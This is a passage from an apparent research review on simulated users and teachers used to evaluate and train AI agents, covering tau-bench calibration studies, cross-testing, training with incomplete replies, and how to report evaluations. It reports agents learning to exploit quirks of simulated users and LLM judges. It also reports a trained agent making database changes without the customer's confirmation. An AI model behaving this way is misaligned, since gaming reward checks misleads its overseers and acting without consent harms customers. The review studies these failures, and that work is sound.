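For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7. The outcome score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points, and the rating score is 100 minus the average difference in survey answers as a percentage of the scale.

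The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing separate groups of human participants with each other gave a score of 92.7, so even a perfect simulator could not be expected to reach 100.

Simulated customers tended to give their details earlier and more completely than people did. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same request in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in the first two turns, compared with 32% for people.

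The models also pushed back less. When the agent found the wrong booking, one person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do. The counts behind this component are approximate because the program searches every message for particular words without checking whether the agent has just made a mistake.

All this should make the agent's work easier, and the success rates are mostly consistent with this. On the same tasks, the same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The rate was lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

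### Ratings and the database check

People answered survey questions about how efficient the agent was, how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. When GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations, its ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance. But it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

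People's answers also disagreed with τ-bench's score. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the database check misses much of what people care about. It does miss efficiency and tone, but it may sometimes be a more accurate measure of task success than people's answers. A customer who reads that the exchange is complete may not notice that the agent picked the wrong keyboard. Lang and colleagues studied this problem, in which an evaluator sees only part of what happened. The interface did show some of the agent's tool calls, but few customers would check them against the policy. Earlier audits also found errors in some τ-bench tasks, so a score of 0 does not always mean the agent was wrong.

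### Better models are not reliably better customers

Within the GPT family, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Other families showed no such progress. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. A possible reason is that developers train models to be clear and helpful, which makes them less suited to playing an annoyed customer who writes very short messages.

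Prompting didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share showing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. They tested only one prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

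A high index does not guarantee accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as between separate groups of people, yet its index of 60.3 was the fourth lowest of the 31. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index and an error of 11.9 points. This is partly because the index includes habits that probably make little difference to the agent, such as using dashes, which appeared in 59% of GPT-5-mini's messages and 1.7% of people's. For someone who only wants to estimate a success rate, the calibration error is more useful than the whole index.

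Zhou and colleagues' calibration errors are also easier to interpret than Seshadri and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success over all the simulators, so a few lucky or unlucky runs rarely put a task in the wrong group. The error between groups of people also shows how much disagreement to expect without a simulator.

### When the simulated user does the work

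In τ-bench, the simulated customer only talks to the agent, which changes the database. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2026) tests assistants that watch a simulated user perform a task, such as cooking in a virtual kitchen, and give advice. The user has to plan and carry out the steps, so its competence directly affects the result.

To measure this effect, the researchers kept Gemini 3.7 Flash as the assistant in 90 cooking episodes and changed the model that played the user:

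| Model playing the user | Finished in time | Finished at all | Words per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% | 229 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% | 215 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% | 424 |

The same assistant's success rate ranged from 2.2% to 28.9%, depending on which model played the cook. Qwen3.8-27B accounts for most of that range. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this smaller model may have had trouble following the complex instructions. With the other three models, the assistant finished between 19 and 26 of the 90 episodes in time, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who used only Qwen would have concluded that the assistant was nearly useless, when much of the problem was the simulated cook.

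The simulated cooks also differed from people in ways that could make the assistant's job harder. In a study with 45 participants, Zheng and colleagues measured efficiency as the time an error-free run would take divided by the time actually taken, counting unfinished tasks as zero. People averaged about 75% and simulated users about 11%. The gap is very large, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the simulated episodes included deliberate mistakes. Simulated users also spoke about 30 times as often as people over the same amount of time. An unrealistic user therefore doesn't always inflate the agent's scores, and no fixed correction would convert simulated scores into human ones.

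### Scores, rankings and users

Like simulated teachers, simulated users can give agents the wrong scores but still rank them correctly. These studies answer different questions: whether the absolute scores are right, whether the ranking of agents is right, and for which users either is true.

| Study | Absolute score | Ranking of agents | Which users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | Tested for one agent on 18 shop tasks | Not tested | Compares dialects, ages and four countries |
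| Zhou and colleagues | Tested for one agent on 165 tasks | Not tested with people | US adults, mostly native English speakers |
| Zheng and colleagues | Shows that it depends on the user model | Not tested for simulated users against people | 45 participants, with no comparison of success by population |

In the human study by Zheng and colleagues, each participant used three assistants and ranked them. Two language-model judges scored the participants' own conversations, and the resulting quality score agreed with 78.5% of the participants' preferences between pairs of assistants. This supports the judges' scoring, but it doesn't show whether simulated users would have ranked the assistants in the same order.

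Rankings could well change between simulated customers and real people if agents differ in how they handle missing information. Suppose one agent carries out clear requests more accurately, and another is better at asking what the customer means. With simulated customers who explain everything, the first might succeed 80% of the time and the second 75%. With people who write three words at a time, the first might fall to 60% and the second only to 68%.

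One result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that such effects are possible. They repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulated customers. The simulators' ranking on the index barely changed, but that ranking does not compare agents. The calibration error for GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 33.9 points to 10.5, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 9.6 to 12.1. Both sets of figures used the same human conversations, so changing the agent probably affected success much more when GPT-3.5-turbo played the customer than when GPT-4o did. If so, the measured gap between two agents depends on which model plays the customer.

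A simulated user can also distort a ranking without behaving oddly enough for the usual checks to detect. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to favour one agent. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing sets of simulator metrics did not detect the bias. The paper therefore treats agreement with a reference ranking as a separate test. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges largely reproduced a human ranking, but they compared finished answers rather than taking part in a conversation. τ-bench still lacks an experiment in which people and simulated customers work through the same tasks with several agents and the two rankings are compared.

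## Training agents against idealised simulated users

An unrealistic simulated customer gives an agent a misleading score on a test such as τ-bench. Training with the same customer also adapts the agent to that customer, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high reward, including behaviour that succeeds only because of a quirk in the customer's replies. Testing the agent with the same customer can't reveal this problem, because the quirk is still there.

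### Strategies that work on only one simulated user

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems described the problem in 2005. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues fitted three simulated users to 697 recorded conversations between people and travel-booking systems, then trained a flight-booking strategy with each one. The simplest, the Bigram model, chooses its reply based only on the system's last action. The Levin model follows more of the conventions of conversation, and the Pietquin model adds a simple goal and memory.

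The system had to find out and confirm the two cities, the date and the time. It scored 25 points for each detail obtained and another 25 for each confirmed, and lost a point for every action. The strategy trained on the Bigram user averaged 129.9 with that user, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system in the recordings, but 62.9 with the Pietquin user. The other two strategies did well with all three users.

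The Bigram strategy often repeated a detail back to the user, such as the destination, without asking anything. The Bigram model had learned that people reply to turns containing such a statement, but not that they may stay silent if the turn contains nothing else. The Pietquin user often stayed silent, so the system wasted many turns.

All three strategies also opened by asking for all four details at once. Schatzmann and colleagues expected this to make real callers hang up or be misunderstood more often, but it had neither effect on any of their simulated users, so testing each strategy on the other simulated users could not reveal the flaw.

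Simulated users built from language models have the same weakness. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating customer-service tasks, trained two agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, one at a low temperature, which makes a language model's wording more predictable, and one at a high temperature. The low-temperature agent earned more reward in training. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, its scores stayed high when DeepSeek played the user. When GPT-4.1 played the user, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Anyone who tested only with DeepSeek would have missed the fall and kept training. With GPT-4.1, the high-temperature agent held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the low-temperature agent. The experiment doesn't identify which habits of the simulated user the low-temperature agent exploited.

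### The cross-test and its diagonal

Cross-model evaluation means training a policy with one simulator and testing it with another. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) argues that if a policy does well with every simulator, the simulator it trained with was probably varied and realistic, so the policy is more likely to do well with people.

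Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, checked this reasoning against people. They built six simulated users for a restaurant-booking task, trained a system with each, and tested every system with every user. Two of the users had hand-written sentences, but one chose what to say next by rules and the other by a model fitted to recorded conversations. Their results form a two-by-two table of success rates:

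| | System trained with the rule-based user | System trained with the fitted user |
|---|---|---|
| Tested with the rule-based user | 97.5% | 30.5% |
| Tested with the fitted user | 98.5% | 99.0% |

The two systems can be compared fairly along a row, where both face the same user. They score about equally with the fitted user, but the system trained with that user mostly fails with the rule-based user. Researchers usually report the scores on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where each system is tested with its own training partner. Both diagonal scores are almost perfect here, but they come from different users, and one user may be easier to serve.

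Shi and colleagues then had 100 crowdworkers try each system and say whether it had solved their problem, with a partial solution counting as half. The system trained with the rule-based user scored 81% and the other 78%, a difference well within the margin of error. The 30.5% in the table was therefore a large underestimate of success with real people. One reason may be that the rule-based user often asked whether anything else was on offer, which the fitted user rarely did.

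Across all six systems, the success rate with a system's own training partner correlated only weakly with how people ranked the systems (rank correlation 0.14). The average success rate over all six simulated users correlated much more strongly (0.83). Six systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the top system in the cross-test, which people also rated highest, came only fifth by the usual measure of success with its own training partner. *ConvLab-3* (2022), a toolkit for dialogue systems, also includes a policy that excelled only with the rule-based user it trained with.

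### Role-played users against learned ones

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, repeated the cross-test with general-purpose chatbots and then ran a study of people. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. Three of the simulated users were one language model told to play a person. The first had plain instructions, the second began with a real person's opening message, and the third also had a persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on what people wrote in about 269,000 real ChatGPT conversations.

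A fifth simulated user took no part in training. It was a held-out simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT. Language-model judges scored every conversation, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real first message | Trained with personas | Trained with learned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
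| Real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out learned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the learned user scored highest in every row. It led the strongest role-play-trained assistant by at most 1.0 point when tested with the role-playing users, by 2.2 with the learned user, and by 6.0 with the held-out simulator. The assistant trained with plain role-play, the most common method, trailed it by 9.6 points with the learned user. Comparing only the diagonal scores, where each assistant is tested with its own training partner, would instead put plain role-play (88.5) ahead of the learned user (82.5) as a training partner.

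In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least five turns. At each turn, they chose between replies from two anonymous assistants and continued from the chosen reply.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learned user against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Learned user against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |
| Plain role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |

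People agreed with the cross-test about which assistant was best. But with the held-out simulator, the assistant trained with plain role-play also scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people saw no clear difference between those two. Language-model judges supplied both the training rewards and the cross-test scores, so some of that lead may come from the assistant learning to score well with such judges.

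The study covered only writing, which participants could do without special skills or private information. Writing is also where the choice of simulated user matters most. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots, the assistant trained with the learned user satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with plain role-play, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Because both assistants shared a single conversation, each often had to continue from the other's reply. The win rates therefore measure which replies people liked, and are weaker evidence of how a whole conversation with either assistant would have gone.

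Simulating the user with a larger language model improved the trained assistant only when the model had learned from people. Role-playing users based on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained assistants of about the same quality. When the simulated user had learned from people, the assistant's WildBench score rose from 60.7% to 64.8% as the user model grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

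### Simulated users that also rate the assistant

Suh and colleagues needed separate language models to judge each conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, by Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), the simulated user also does the judging. Before each message, it writes an evaluation of the assistant's last reply, consisting of a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether the user would praise or criticise the reply. The assistant never sees this evaluation, but the rating can be used as the assistant's reward.

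Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the evaluations that the simulator learned from, by reading real conversations and inferring what the users had probably thought. On 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, the simulator's ratings still had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ratings, depending on the simulator's size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes.

Naous and colleagues then trained a small assistant with five combinations of simulated user and reward:

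| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | None | 28.8% |
| Prompted to play a user | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted to play a user | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with private evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with private evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

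The simulator with private evaluations trained the best assistant, but only 1.6 points separate the best trained assistant from the worst, while all of them gained at least 11 points. The researchers sampled answers three times from each trained assistant but do not report repeated training runs, so the order could easily change in a new run. The more reliable benefit is that dropping the separate judge cut the computation for training by more than half.

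Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the final score by marking each answer against its WildBench checklist of requirements. The simulator learned to imitate evaluations written by the same model, so an assistant trained on those ratings may have learned to write answers that Gemini in particular rates highly. WildBench also supplies the conversation so far and asks for a single reply, so it can't show whether an assistant has learned to ask a useful question and act on the answer. Teaching this skill is a large part of the reason for training with a simulated user.

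### Users who leave things out

If idealised users say too much, one remedy is to train agents with users who say less. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program to remove each sentence of the simulated user's replies with a probability of 0%, 20% or 40%, leaving a mark that something had been inaudible. The agent might read that a customer wants to return a water bottle but miss the order number. They left the simulated user's instructions unchanged, since telling a language model to be vague may also change the user's goals and behaviour. The simulated user's own record of the conversation stayed complete, so it carried on as if the agent had heard everything.

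They had first tried to create weaker users with a smaller language model. One agent trained with a 20-billion-parameter user and another with a 120-billion-parameter user. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outperformed the other with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller user and 8.8 for the larger. After eight passes, the agent trained with the larger user did better with the smaller user, and the two agents tied with the larger user. Each agent was trained only once and the differences were within the noise, so the results don't support using model size as a measure of how demanding a user is.

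The next table shows success rates for the larger of the two agents, trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. ToolWOZ is a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions.

| Replies during training | τ²-bench, complete replies | τ²-bench, 40% removed | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
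| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% removed | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

The agent trained with complete replies scored 12.7 points lower on τ²-bench and 10.9 points lower on ToolWOZ when replies were incomplete. Training with incomplete replies did not recover the loss. The agent trained that way dropped only about 8 points on τ²-bench when sentences were missing, but this was because it scored lower with complete replies, not because it was more robust. Neither mixing complete and incomplete replies nor removing more sentences as training went on improved scores by more than the variation between runs, which reached 6.1 points across three runs of one set-up.

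Instructing the agents to check for missing information made them ask five times as often after a gap but did not clearly change their success. The researchers also copied 150 conversations at a point where something important seemed to be missing, and continued each in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 conversations where a later audit confirmed the loss. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

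Training with complete replies also made the agent more likely to make changes without confirmation. When the removed sentence was the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward on these tasks depends only on the final database, and a cooperative simulated customer nearly always agrees to changes that a real customer might refuse, so waiting for the answer did not increase the agent's reward.

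Bao and colleagues got better results by changing the learning algorithm. GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit for the outcome. In their method, STAGPO, the agent notes what the task requires and what is still missing, and the algorithm compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. With 40% of sentences removed from the simulated users' replies in both training and testing, STAGPO raised the larger agent's success on ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5%. Most of this improvement came from assigning credit better, because STAGPO reached 80.8% on the same test after training only on complete replies. Training on incomplete replies added only 0.7 points for the larger agent and 3.9 points for the smaller one, and even the 3.9 points is within the spread between runs.

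Each missing sentence leaves a mark, which makes this problem easier than it would be with people, who leave things out without any sign. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated training environments, describes a different approach, which rewrites precise requests as vague ones. The agent in that work learned to ask for clarification only when necessary, but it was rewarded for how it dealt with the user as well as for finishing the task.

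### Which remedies have been tried on people

Simulators fitted to human data have the strongest support, because people preferred the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with one, but the 2019 restaurant study is a reason not to treat that as a general rule. In that study, all three systems trained with rule-based users solved more of people's problems, on average, than the matching systems trained with fitted users, though one of the differences was within the margin of error. The fitted users mostly followed the common paths in about 1,300 recorded conversations, so the systems trained with them had little practice with anything else. Yet volunteers who read sample conversations gave their highest overall rating to one of the fitted users, which suggests that a simulated user can seem convincing to readers and still be a poor choice for training.

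The same study includes a small test, with people, of whether varying a simulated user's wording helps. Two of its rule-based users differed only in wording, with one using a few templates and the other using real people's sentences. Systems trained with the template user solved 81% of people's problems, compared with 91% for the other. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is suggestive at best. People have not tried the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with personas, and *LOGIGEN*'s evidence for a less predictable user comes from another language model.

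*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combines human data with deliberate variety. It fine-tunes a simulator on real conversations and then trains it to show 13 awkward habits found in them, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held for all nine test users, who were new to both groups of agents, but all nine were simulated. The paper also compares success rates on τ-bench with a rate of 63.6% for a GPT-5.5 agent serving human users. Zhou and colleagues had measured exactly that rate with the older GPT-5.2. If the figure is theirs, part of the gap between simulated and real customers comes from the change of agent.

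Bao and colleagues tested withholding information only with simulated users, so there is no evidence yet that it helps with real people. In their experiments, it didn't reliably help even with the simulated users it was meant for.

Fitted simulators also become less reliable as the assistant trains. They imitate people who were talking to an older assistant, and as the new assistant changes, its conversations reach situations the recordings don't cover. The simulator may respond unrealistically in these situations, and the assistant can learn to exploit those responses. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a turn or two, although an assistant trained that way may never learn that asking a question now can help several turns later. They also suggest collecting new conversations with the updated assistant and refitting the simulator,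 which brings back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

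## Designing and reporting an evaluation

Testing with simulated humans ranked algorithms much the same way as testing with real people in some of the experiments described so far, but not in others. Nobody can yet predict when the rankings will match, so a good evaluation includes several checks that could reveal a wrong conclusion. The eight steps below provide these checks for scripted teachers and, with small changes, for language models that play the user.

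| Step | Common mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Measuring one thing and claiming another | The results come from an oracle teacher, but the conclusion is about people |
| 2. Choose a panel of teachers that includes the oracle | Testing only the kind of error the method was built to handle | The test noise follows the same formula as the method's own assumptions |
| 3. Match error rates and vary where the errors fall | Setting every teacher to the same β | The paper gives β but not the share of wrong labels |
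| 4. Tune on some teachers and hold others out | Tuning again for each test teacher | The appendix lists different settings for each teacher |
| 5. Fix the feedback budget | Giving one method more labels than another | The learning curves count training steps, and the label counts are missing |
| 6. Run enough seeds and report intervals | Taking a lucky run for a better method | Three runs, the best mean in bold, and no intervals |
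| 7. Repeat the decisive comparison with people | Giving human labels only to the new method | The human results have no row for a rival |
| 8. Publish the simulator's settings or prompts | Describing the simulator in a sentence | Another laboratory cannot reproduce the labels |

### The claim and the panel

An absolute score is a prediction about what will happen with people, for example that an agent will complete 70% of customers' requests, so it needs a small calibration error against people. A ranking of methods can tolerate more error. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, a book on simulated users of search engines, recommender systems and chatbots, point out that it is enough if simulated users put the systems in the same order as people do. A robustness claim is about how far performance falls when the feedback gets worse. It doesn't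 require any one teacher to resemble a person, but it applies to people only if people's errors fall within the range that the panel covers.

Stating the claim first also commits the researcher to a single result that will decide it. Testing two methods with four teachers, three tasks and two measures gives 24 comparisons, and a new method that is no better than the old one will still come out ahead in some of them by chance.

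The panel should include the oracle because if a method fails with error-free labels, label errors can't be the cause. A reasonable minimum adds a teacher with uniform noise, one whose errors all fall on a particular kind of comparison, and one that can label a pair as a tie. B-Pref's settings cover most of these, and a rule for feature-dependent noise can produce the concentrated errors. At least one teacher should violate the assumption that the new method relies on. For a filter like RIME's, that means a teacher whose errors fall on close pairs.

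To match error rates, the experimenter can collect a fixed pool of pairs from agents at several stages of training and count how often each teacher contradicts the oracle. Suppose half the pairs differ by 0.5 in total reward and the other half by 3. At β = 1, a noisy teacher is wrong on 38% of the close pairs and 5% of the others, or 21% overall. Raising β to 2.8 lowers the overall rate to 10%, with nearly all the errors on close pairs. A teacher that flips 10% of labels at random has the same error rate, but half of its errors fall on the pairs that differ by 3. Any difference in results between these two teachers comes from where the errors fall. Since algorithms choose their own queries, the report should also give the error rate on the pairs each algorithm asked about.

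### Tuning, budgets and seeds

For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned all the settings of each algorithm separately for each task. Simulated labels make this practical, but someone working with people couldn't do it. Trying 20 settings with 2,000 queries each uses 40,000 labels, which would take a person 33 to 56 hours at three to five seconds per query. People who deploy such a method will probably tune it in simulation and keep the settings. To test it fairly, researchers should do the same, tuning it with some of the simulated teachers, freezing the settings, and then running it once with the held-out teachers. If a disappointing result leads them to change a setting, that teacher is no longer held out. For conversations, the held-out simulator should come from a different model family than the simulators used for tuning, and it shouldn't share a model with the judge that supplies the training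 reward.

The budget should count every query shown to the teacher, including those it skips. If a teacher skips 40% of 1,000 pairs, the learner receives 600 labels, but a person would have to watch all 1,000 pairs. A method that performs best with 2,000 queries is of little use to someone who can collect only 200, so evaluations should compare normalised returns at several maximum budgets, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

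A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so each seed gives a different run of the same experiment. Lee and colleagues used ten runs and reported 95% intervals. Whether ten is enough depends on how much the runs vary. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the difference between two methods with ten runs each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{10} + \frac{0.15^2}{10}} \approx 0.067$$

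and a 95% interval of about ±0.14. A lead of 0.07 would then mean very little. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 70 runs per method, so on many tasks researchers can only establish large differences.

When a simulated user tests an agent, the tasks are a sample too, so running the same 18 tasks a hundred times doesn't show how the agent would do on others. A bootstrap interval can include this uncertainty. To compute one, the evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the evaluator reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

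*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026), a toolkit for testing simulated users of search engines, adds a check that leaves out one simulator at a time to see whether the ranking of search systems changes. In the paper's data, the best system stayed on top every time, but the systems in the middle moved noticeably. A paper with such results could reasonably name a winner, but it shouldn't put much weight on the difference between fourth and fifth place.

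### An example with invented scores

Suppose a researcher has followed the first six steps with two methods, P and Q. The scores below are invented normalised returns.

| Teacher | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Uniform noise | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Systematic error | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ties | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A paper that used only the oracle would recommend P, but Q has the better mean and worst case. Q is never more than 0.07 behind P, while P is 0.30 behind Q with the systematic teacher.

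Neither the mean nor the worst case is enough to determine which algorithm is better. The mean weights every teacher equally, so it depends on how many of each kind the researcher happened to include. Adding four more oracle-like teachers would put P ahead. The worst case depends only on the harshest teacher in the panel, even if no real person resembles it.

It is more useful to ask what the users would have to be like for P to be the right choice. Suppose each user trains their own agent, and a share s of users make the systematic error while the rest answer like the oracle. The average returns are

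$$P:\; 0.95(1-s) + 0.30\,s \qquad\qquad Q:\; 0.88(1-s) + 0.60\,s$$

The two are equal when 0.07(1 − s) = 0.30s, which gives s = 0.07/0.37, or about 19%. P is better only if fewer than about 19% of users make the systematic error. The researcher has to measure that share in people, because no simulation can supply it.

The 19% threshold is uncertain because it depends on P's small lead with the oracle. It would be 6% if the true lead were 0.02 and 29% if the lead were 0.12. The researcher should therefore add runs to the oracle comparison before recruiting anyone.

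The calculation also wouldn't apply to a single agent trained on everyone's labels. If 15% of people make the systematic error, the majority is still right on every kind of comparison, so a method that follows the majority might do almost as well as with the oracle. Someone planning to pool labels should simulate the pool, with 15% of the labels from the systematic teacher, instead of averaging the rows of the table.

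### The human check

To estimate the share of systematic teachers, the researcher could show each person ten pairs that the systematic teacher gets wrong, mixed with other pairs, and count anyone who gets at least nine of those ten wrong as systematic. Someone who guesses would do that about 1% of the time. If 12 of 100 people met this standard, the 95% interval for the share would run from 7% to 20%, which includes the threshold of 19%. If 24 of 200 did, the interval would run from 8% to 17%, which is below the threshold, so P would be the better choice.

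That answer still assumes that everyone else behaves like the oracle. A direct test is to train both P and Q on human labels, with different people for each run, and then ask new people which of the two resulting agents does the task better. The judges shouldn't know which agent is which or see the ground-truth reward. If they prefer one agent 57% of the time, about the lead that Suh and colleagues' learned user gave their assistant, an 80% chance of detecting that preference takes roughly 400 independent comparisons. Several answers from the same person count for less than the same number from different people.

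Testing every method on people would be wasteful. Balog and Zhai describe simulation as an intermediate stage that narrows many possible systems down to a few, which people then test. In the example, the decisive comparison is between P and Q, so both need human labels. One method that did badly in simulation is also worth testing on people, in case its poor result came from an error in the simulator.

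### What to publish

For a scripted teacher, researchers should report the choice rule, every setting, the reward scale, the segment length and the measured error rate. For a language model that plays the user, they should report the exact model version, the temperature, the full prompt, any user profiles, what the simulated user can see, and the rule for ending a conversation. Balog and Zhai warn that later versions of a language model may behave differently, so the prompt is not enough to repeat the experiment once a company withdraws the model. Publishing the conversations at least lets others rescore them.

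Researchers should read user profiles carefully before publication. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues describe a profile that a language model wrote from a real conversation about building a voice assistant. The profile listed two speech programs as requirements, but the agent had introduced them. The user had asked only for accurate speech models that run on an ordinary processor. A simulated user with this profile would require every new agent to use the programs the old agent chose.

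Some of this record-keeping can be automatic. With every run, Zerhoudi's toolkit records where the data came from and saves a configuration hash, a short code that changes if any setting does. It also counts the data discarded during preparation. Loading one well-known search log removed 14,311 sessions because they contained only one query, and papers using the log rarely report that number. The equivalent for preference learning is the number of pairs that the teacher skipped or the program filtered out.

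### Testers with a known answer

Before using a simulated user to compare systems, a researcher can check whether it reproduces a known difference between systems. Zhang, Liu and Zhai (2017) proposed a general framework for evaluating search systems with simulated sessions, but did not settle how far to trust a given simulator. *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators* (Labhishetty and Zhai, 2021) addresses this with "testers". The simplest tester is a pair of systems, one of which is expected to perform better. The simulated user tries both and passes if the expected system scores higher. A simulator's reliability is the share of testers it passes.

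The idea is easy to apply in other fields. A tester for a simulated customer could pair a service agent with a copy that can't look up orders. A tester for a simulated teacher could pair an algorithm that receives 2,000 labels with the same algorithm limited to 100. But passing easy testers proves little, because a simulator that can detect a missing tool may still fail to distinguish between two good agents.

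The testers can also be wrong, since the system assumed to be better may not be. Labhishetty and Zhai later estimated the reliability of testers and simulators together. Their method rates a simulator as more reliable if it passes reliable testers, and a tester as more reliable if reliable simulators pass it, alternating repeatedly between the two calculations. If most of the simulators share a flaw, a tester that exposes it will look unreliable and count for less, a risk Balog and Zhai don't raise in their account of the method. Sun et al. (2022), in *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, took a safer approach. They built testers by varying how much of the conversation a system could use, how well it could search, and how much training data it had, then checked the systems' actual performance with benchmarks, interactive tests and human evaluation.

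Zerhoudi's experiments show why rankings need checking even if the simulated user seems lifelike. A common way to test realism is to train a classifier to tell real sessions from simulated ones. The classifier's AUC is 0.5 if it can only guess and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The next table shows results on 1,257 real search sessions. The last column is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the simulated user ranks ten search systems correctly, −1 if it reverses the order and about 0 if the order is random.

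| Simulated user | Classifier score | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Position-based click model | 0.577 | 0.778 |
| Clicks by rank only, ignoring relevance | 0.747 | −0.067 |
| Click model with a stopping rule | 0.768 | 0.822 |
| Imitation of a language-model user | 0.804 | 0.956 |

The simulated user that ignored relevance was harder to tell from real people than two of the others, but its ranking was no better than chance. The simulated user that was easiest to tell from real people produced the best ranking. Across 48 combinations of simulator, dataset and seed, the classifier score had almost no correlation with ranking accuracy (0.09). The difference between real and simulated users in how far down the page they clicked predicted ranking accuracy better, with a correlation of −0.43.

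The 48 correlations come from only four simulated users and two datasets, so they provide less evidence than 48 independent results would. The ten search systems were also artificial, made by mixing the correct relevance judgments with different amounts of noise. The three successful simulators click partly based on relevance, and the same judgments define the correct ranking, so some of their success is built into the test.

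### VISTA

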